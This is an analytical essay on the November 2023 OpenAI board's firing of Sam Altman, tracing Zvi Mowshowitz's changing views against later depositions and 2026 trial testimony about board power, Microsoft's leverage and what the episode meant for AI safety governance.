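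Altman was angry about the paper. In an email to colleagues that the New York Times obtained, he said he had reprimanded Toner and that the paper was dangerous to OpenAI while the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote. Toner defended the paper as academic work but later apologised to the board for not foreseeing how people might take it.

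Altman then approached other directors one at a time about replacing Toner. When they compared these conversations, some felt he had misrepresented them to each other as supporting her removal. The New York Times later reported that he had falsely claimed McCauley wanted Toner gone. Someone familiar with Altman's side told the New Yorker that he admitted being "ham-fisted" but denied trying to manipulate anyone.

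Mowshowitz built his first full explanation around this quarrel. "The Battle of the Board", published on 22 November, described the whole affair as a fight for control of OpenAI that Altman had started. Altman and Brockman held two of the six board seats. Mowshowitz argued that with Toner gone, Altman could have reshaped the rest of the board, so the other directors had to act before he did. One reader objected that the four directors had gentler options, such as using their majority to add directors or to remove Altman from the board while keeping him as chief executive. Another replied that the four had only briefly come together, and that Altman would have kept trying for as long as he was there.

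The pseudonymous writer Gwern, who collected the leaks in the comments under the post, gave a more specific account. He thought the board had been deadlocked, with Altman, Brockman and Sutskever on one side and the independent directors on the other, and neither side able to appoint anyone new. He thought Altman moved against Toner to break the tie, believing he had Sutskever's support. When a commenter pointed out that a tied vote would have left Toner in her seat, Gwern answered that Altman never intended to hold a vote and was using the paper to press her to leave.

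Gwern also thought that Sutskever switched sides on 15 November, two days before the firing, when a Slack discussion made him realize what was going on. The Wall Street Journal had reported that Sutskever was in a channel where executives discussed Toner and the need to shed OpenAI's links with effective altruism.

Sutskever's deposition contradicts Gwern's theory that the Slack messages turned him against Altman, though they may have hardened his resolve. He had been considering Altman's removal for "at least a year", and held off proposing it only because it wasn't feasible. He was waiting for a time when "the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam", and several directors then left in quick succession. The long period of doubt also weakens Gwern's claim that Altman sincerely supported the board's powers until OpenAI's recent success changed his mind. Murati had listed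 her complaints about his management in September 2022, before ChatGPT came out.

Gwern was right about the importance of the numbers, though, and Sutskever's own account supports him. Sutskever had some sympathy with Altman over Toner's paper. He found it "a strange thing for her to do" and "not far from obviously inappropriate", and at one point told Altman that he supported removing Toner. So Altman had good reason to count on him, and Sutskever can't have acted mainly to protect her.

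The struggle for control explains why the firing happened in November 2023 better than why the directors wanted it. They already distrusted Altman, and for the first time they had the votes to remove him. His attempt to force Toner out then gave them another example of the conduct they objected to and a reason to act quickly. Mowshowitz reached much the same conclusion in 2025, writing that Sutskever and Murati had good reasons of their own, "combined with Altman's attempt to use lying to oust Helen Toner".

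### From "no villains" to "no trust"

In point 40 of the post, Mowshowitz saw no villains. Two days later, he blamed Altman for starting the fight and called the move against Toner "a smoking gun", although he still thought Altman sincerely believed that his way was best for everyone. He also wrote that he couldn't fault Altman for seeking power, since power was useful for nearly any goal.

By 2025, after reading the deposition, Mowshowitz thought Altman had "a rather severe (even for his peer group) lying and manipulation problem", and he rejected Achiam's defence as clearly inaccurate. But he also said he would not want to swap Altman for a generic replacement. In 2026, he treated Altman's frequent lying as already well known, and argued that the lies look forgivable only when considered one at a time. He was angriest about a promise to give OpenAI's Superalignment team a fifth of the company's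 computing power. People who worked on or close to the team told the New Yorker that it got one to two percent.

Mowshowitz did not accept every accusation against Altman. He complained that the New Yorker's article belonged to the "make it look suspicious" school of journalism, and he believed Altman over Musk about their early quarrel. This makes his low opinion of Altman's honesty more credible.

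He was less accurate about his own record. In 2025 he wrote that, "As I said at the time," the attempt to fire Altman "was mostly not a fight over AI safety" but was about "ordinary business issues". Points 17 and 29 partly support the first half of this, but point 11 nearly contradicts it. In "The Battle of the Board", he wrote that the independent directors wanted "a more cautious approach" to building AI and that Sutskever was reportedly worried about Altman's speed. He listed OpenAI's reported lobbying to weaken the EU's AI law among the actions that might have alarmed them. He said then that the fight was about control and that nobody knew for certain why the board had acted. He did not say that it was about ordinary business, and "ordinary" does not quite fit now either, given what Murati has since told the court about the safety review.

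## Whether the board could have prevailed, and what was at stake for AI safety

In point 22, Mowshowitz asked what the weekend would show about where power ultimately lay, whether a charismatic leader mattered more than the rules, and whether a corporate structure could help at all against "commercial interests and profit motives".

Whether the board could prevail was a safety question for people worried about existential risk, even if the firing had little to do with safety. OpenAI's founders had put a nonprofit board above the company so that people with no financial stake could stop it if its technology became too dangerous. Two days after the post, Mowshowitz called it a "critical flaw" that the directors' only real powers were to choose the chief executive and new directors. If they couldn't enforce a dismissal, they had no real way to stop the company.

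The directors' choice of Shear gives some idea of what they wanted. Mowshowitz praised Shear for taking existential risk seriously and supported this in point 30. Shear had spoken in favor of slowing AI development, though not of stopping it, and put the chance of catastrophe between 5 and 50 percent. But he wrote that he would not have taken the job unless the board supported selling OpenAI's models. The directors were therefore not trying to close the company or withdraw its products, yet most of the staff turned against them within three days.

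### Two views of the board's power

According to point 19, investors, founders and technology people on Twitter agreed almost unanimously that no board, whatever its legal powers, should fire the man who had built the company or endanger its value. They thought employees, shareholders and partners were right to take back control. In point 21, Mowshowitz wrote that people concerned about existential risk replied that OpenAI had its unusual structure for exactly this situation. Most of them also thought the board had handled the firing terribly.

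The second group was right about the board's legal powers. OpenAI had warned its investors that it might never make a profit, and the directors had been open about how they saw their job. D'Angelo told Forbes that January that there was "no outcome" in which OpenAI became one of the five biggest technology companies. When people called the firing a coup, Sutskever answered that the board was doing its duty to the nonprofit's mission. Toner told the Wall Street Journal in December that the directors had wanted to strengthen OpenAI and make it better able to achieve its mission (Fortune, 2023).

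Altman's supporters had a better argument about the staff than about the investors. A board needs staff to carry out its mission, and it can't do much for humanity if hardly any of them trust it. In their letter, the employees told the directors that the board had "jeopardized all of this work" and lacked the competence to oversee OpenAI. That complaint is about judgement, and it would hold even if nobody at the company owned a share. But if a board always needed the staff's trust to act, it could never remove a chief executive with a loyal staff, which would defeat the purpose of having such a board.

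### "Consistent with the mission"

The employees' most damaging charge was that the directors had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". According to Sutskever's deposition, the executives told the board at a meeting that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner answered that it would be consistent, and Sutskever thought she had put it "even more directly than that". He could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but at that point his answer was "definitely 'No'".

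Some LessWrong readers thought Toner's remark reflected well on the board. OpenAI's mission was for AGI to benefit humanity, and its charter allowed for the possibility that others would build it. If the company were about to create something that would kill everyone, closing it would serve the mission better than continuing. One reader compared this to a cell that dies instead of turning cancerous. The remark also made sense as a bargaining position, because executives who know that a board will never let the company fail can get whatever they want by threatening to destroy it. Mowshowitz defended Toner two days after the post, interpreting her as meaning that an OpenAI under Altman's full control, racing ahead without enough care, might be worse for the mission than no OpenAI in its existing form.

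The principle is hard to fault, but it fitted that weekend badly. If OpenAI had collapsed, its researchers could have continued the same work under Altman at Microsoft, which was about to offer all of them jobs, with no charter and no nonprofit above them. Toner came to see the force of this argument. According to Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*, she testified that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the mission.

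Other readers accepted the principle but objected to the board's refusal to explain itself. One compared the board to a person who campaigns for fire sprinklers, shouts "fire", floods the building and then refuses to say where the fire was. That person, the reader argued, should not be surprised when the neighbours want to take away the switch. This is the best objection to what the board did, because a power to destroy a company worth tens of billions of dollars is tolerable only if the people holding it give reasons that others can check. The directors' silence was also inconsistent with their stated reason for firing Altman, which was that he had not been candid.

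### What each side could threaten

The directors had exactly the four votes out of six that they needed to fire Altman. After Altman and Brockman were gone, the other three directors still had a majority of the remaining board even when Sutskever changed his mind. No rule required them to give in, but they had no leverage over the company's employees.

Many of those people had money at stake. In point 12, Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI had been a few weeks away from a share sale that valued it at $86 billion, with more buyers than shares. Employees stood to cash out some of their shares, and the firing put this in doubt. But money doesn't explain every signature on the letter, since Sutskever testified that he had not been worried about losing his stake.

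OpenAI's staff could have left for Microsoft. According to The American Bazaar, Nadella testified that Microsoft had done the legal work for a new subsidiary within 24 hours of the firing, and that hiring Altman and his team might cost nearly $25 billion. This was almost twice the $13 billion Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, but less than a third of OpenAI's planned valuation, so Microsoft could have had most of what made OpenAI valuable at a steep discount.

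The employee letter shows how quickly the board's position collapsed. Mowshowitz first counted 505 signatures out of 700 employees, or 72 percent, then corrected the staff size to 770, which lowered the share to 66 percent. The count reportedly rose to about 650, or 84 percent, and Field put the final number at more than 750, or about 97 percent. After the first few hundred signatures, signing probably took little courage, and not signing may have taken more. The later signatures are therefore weaker evidence of what employees thought of Altman, though they added just as much to the letter's threat as the earlier ones.

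Late on Sunday, the employees' threat to quit did not seem to be enough alone. When Altman asked Murati whether to send the board the letter, she told him it "wouldn't matter". She wrote that the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and just did not want Altman's "hand on agi". By the next morning, after Microsoft had made its offer public and Sutskever had signed the letter, she thought the directors were close to resigning. Toner testified that Microsoft's involvement made the threat to leave much more credible and gave Altman "significantly more leverage". She also told the Wall Street Journal that the company had used an "intimidation tactic" to get her to bring Altman back.

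Mowshowitz wrote in point 23 that nobody knew what leverage Microsoft had brought to the talks. Nadella has since acknowledged messages in which he vetoed some candidates for the new board and approved others. Taylor, who now chairs the board, said that the outgoing directors technically made the appointments. Both statements can be true, and together they come close to answering point 22. The nonprofit's directors kept the formal power to choose their successors, but Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had a say in whom they chose.

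### Whether openness would have won

In point 10, Mowshowitz called the removal "insufficiently considered and planned and massively botched". The trial has produced plenty of evidence for this view. Lopatto (2026), who covered Toner's testimony for The Verge, reported that the directors had not let Altman or Brockman give their side, pulled their personnel files, or taken advice from Microsoft or other investors. Nadella said he couldn't get clear answers about why they had acted. "It was amateur city, as far as I was concerned," he testified, according to Courthouse News.

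The board's silence about its reasons is the hardest part to excuse. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* describes a meeting at which Murati and other executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain the firing or resign, or else the executive team would quit. The employees complained in their letter that they had repeatedly asked for specific facts and had never received "any written evidence", although the directors had the 52-page Sutskever memo.

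The board may have had reasons to withhold an explanation. Mowshowitz suggested at the time that it had no single damning example, and that people who hear ten small ones tend to judge the case by the weakest. An explanation could also have brought legal trouble. Most of the memo's screenshots had come from Murati, so publishing them would have exposed her just after the board had put her in charge.

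Mowshowitz became surer over time that the board had made a mistake by not explaining why it fired Altman. In November 2023, he wrote that we would never know whether an explanation could have won over enough employees. By 2025, he thought that if the directors had been forthcoming from the start and "otherwise executed well, it would have worked", and that Murati could have been chief executive. He considered her refusal to back the directors especially damaging.

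A subscriber who commented on the newsletter version of the post took the opposite view, arguing that if a nonprofit laboratory ever does slow down, some giant company will offer "approximately $infinity to hire everyone away". The commenter thought the weekend had proved that no amount of candour would help.

Some good evidence supports Mowshowitz's view. The employees were asking for reasons, so at least some of them thought reasons might matter. Microsoft at first said it was committed to OpenAI without Altman, and joined the investors pressing for his return only on Saturday, as Fortune (2023) reported. Nadella testified that he offered the jobs because employees were already planning to leave. If so, the revolt came before Microsoft's money, and a board that had prevented the revolt might never have had to compete with that money.

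But the two people whose support the board most needed did hear its case, and neither was persuaded. Murati told Altman that the directors had walked her through "all the reasons and the issues with you", and she kept working for his return. Nadella heard about a "consistent pattern of lying" and suspected jealousy or miscommunication. Mowshowitz's claim therefore depends heavily on the condition "otherwise executed well". The directors would have needed Murati's public support before they acted, and it is far from clear that she would have given it.

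With her support and a few documents on Friday afternoon, the board would have had a fair chance of prevailing. Mowshowitz claimed more than that, but a fair chance is enough to show that the weekend did not prove the reader's point, since nobody found out what Microsoft's money could do against a board that had explained its decision.

The reader was more persuasive about the future. Shear was offering to keep the business going, so employees who stayed would have kept their work and probably much of their wealth. A board that stopped a profitable model because it was dangerous would be asking employees to give up both. It would also have to persuade them of a danger that might not yet have harmed anyone, while a competitor offered to let them continue. Even if openness could have been enough to remove Altman in 2023, it might not be enough in the emergency that OpenAI's founders had in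 mind.

### Whether the affair discredited AI safety

In point 20, Mowshowitz wrote that investors were predicting the firing would discredit EA and AI safety "forever". He remarked that they said this every week, but that this time it was far louder and more credible.

Much of the blame fell on EA, and later evidence suggests that most of it was undeserved. Sutskever and Murati supplied most of the documented case against Altman, and their complaints were about his honesty and management. Mowshowitz called EA and the AI safety movement scapegoats, and described blaming them as "a brilliant response" that buried Altman's misdeeds. He gave no evidence that anyone had planned it. Suspicion of EA was not absurd, since Toner had once worked at Open Philanthropy, a large funder with close ties to EA, and the board had talked to Anthropic about a merger. OpenAI's lawyer was still asking about such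 connections two years later at Sutskever's deposition, where she had him confirm that Holden Karnofsky, whom he associated with Open Philanthropy, was married to Daniela Amodei of Anthropic.

The new board was a more concrete loss for AI safety. Nadella testified that he had proposed "mostly general business leaders" because he "didn't think the challenge was safety". OpenAI did add a safety specialist, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, to the board in August 2024. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, Kolter told the court that about 200 people at OpenAI worked on safety and that in his experience the company had not put profit first.

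Kolter joined three months after OpenAI lost the two leaders of its superalignment team, which studied how to control AI far more capable than people. Sutskever, who left in May 2024, told the court that the team had been doing "the most important work for the long term", as Piedmont Exedra (2026) reported. Jan Leike, the other leader, left the same month, saying that management had not given the team the resources it had promised. He went to Anthropic, and OpenAI disbanded the team, according to Fortune (2024). Leike had worked through the weekend of the firing and publicly told the board to resign.

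It's hard to say how much of this the firing caused. According to the New Yorker article that Mowshowitz discussed in 2026, Leike complained that his team was getting only a small fraction of the promised computing power, and Murati told him the commitment had never been realistic. That suggests the team would have been short of computing power even without the firing. But before the firing, one of the team's two leaders sat on the board that could dismiss the chief executive, and afterwards neither of them did.

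### The restructuring and the verdict

In October 2025, OpenAI replaced its capped-profit company with a public benefit corporation, a business that can make unlimited profits but has a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the shares and Microsoft about 27 percent. The nonprofit's board still controls the company, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware approved the arrangement.

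In OpenAI's defense, its lawyers told the jury that the foundation had roughly $200 billion in assets and was probably the best-resourced nonprofit in the world. The old terms gave the nonprofit little of the early payouts. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, calculated that it would get about $6 billion of the first $275 billion due to investors and the nonprofit, while Microsoft would get $92 billion. But the nonprofit was also to receive whatever remained after everyone had been paid. The restructuring removed the caps on Microsoft's returns, as GeekWire noted, so the foundation gave up its claim to that remainder, which would be enormous if OpenAI succeeds on the scale its founders imagined. Mowshowitz has called this potentially the greatest theft in human history.

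For safety, control matters more than the size of the foundation's stake. All but one of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so nearly the same people are responsible for both the mission and the business. Microsoft now has rights to OpenAI's technology even after AGI, which the original licence excluded. Altman testified that these rights would not override a safety decision, because Microsoft could commercialise only what OpenAI chose to. The directors can still dismiss him, at least on paper. But the company is now worth $852 billion, almost ten times the valuation at stake when the directors dismissed him in 2023, and anyone who tried to dismiss him again would face investors and employees with far more to lose.

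Musk's lawsuit did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. On 18 May 2026, a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case (Michigan Public, 2026). According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, the statute of limitations barred both of his claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, so the jury never had to decide whether Microsoft had aided a breach. Musk said he would appeal. Because the ruling was about deadlines, it leaves most of Mowshowitz's question in point 22, "What is the law? Do we have law?", unanswered.

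The prediction that nobody would ever take AI safety seriously again has not come true, even at OpenAI. When Musk accused the company of putting profit ahead of safety, it defended its safety work in court. Kolter, a witness for the defence, testified that OpenAI gives its models safety training and monitors how people use them after release, KTVU reported. His testimony does not show whether the directors could stop a product that Altman wanted to release.
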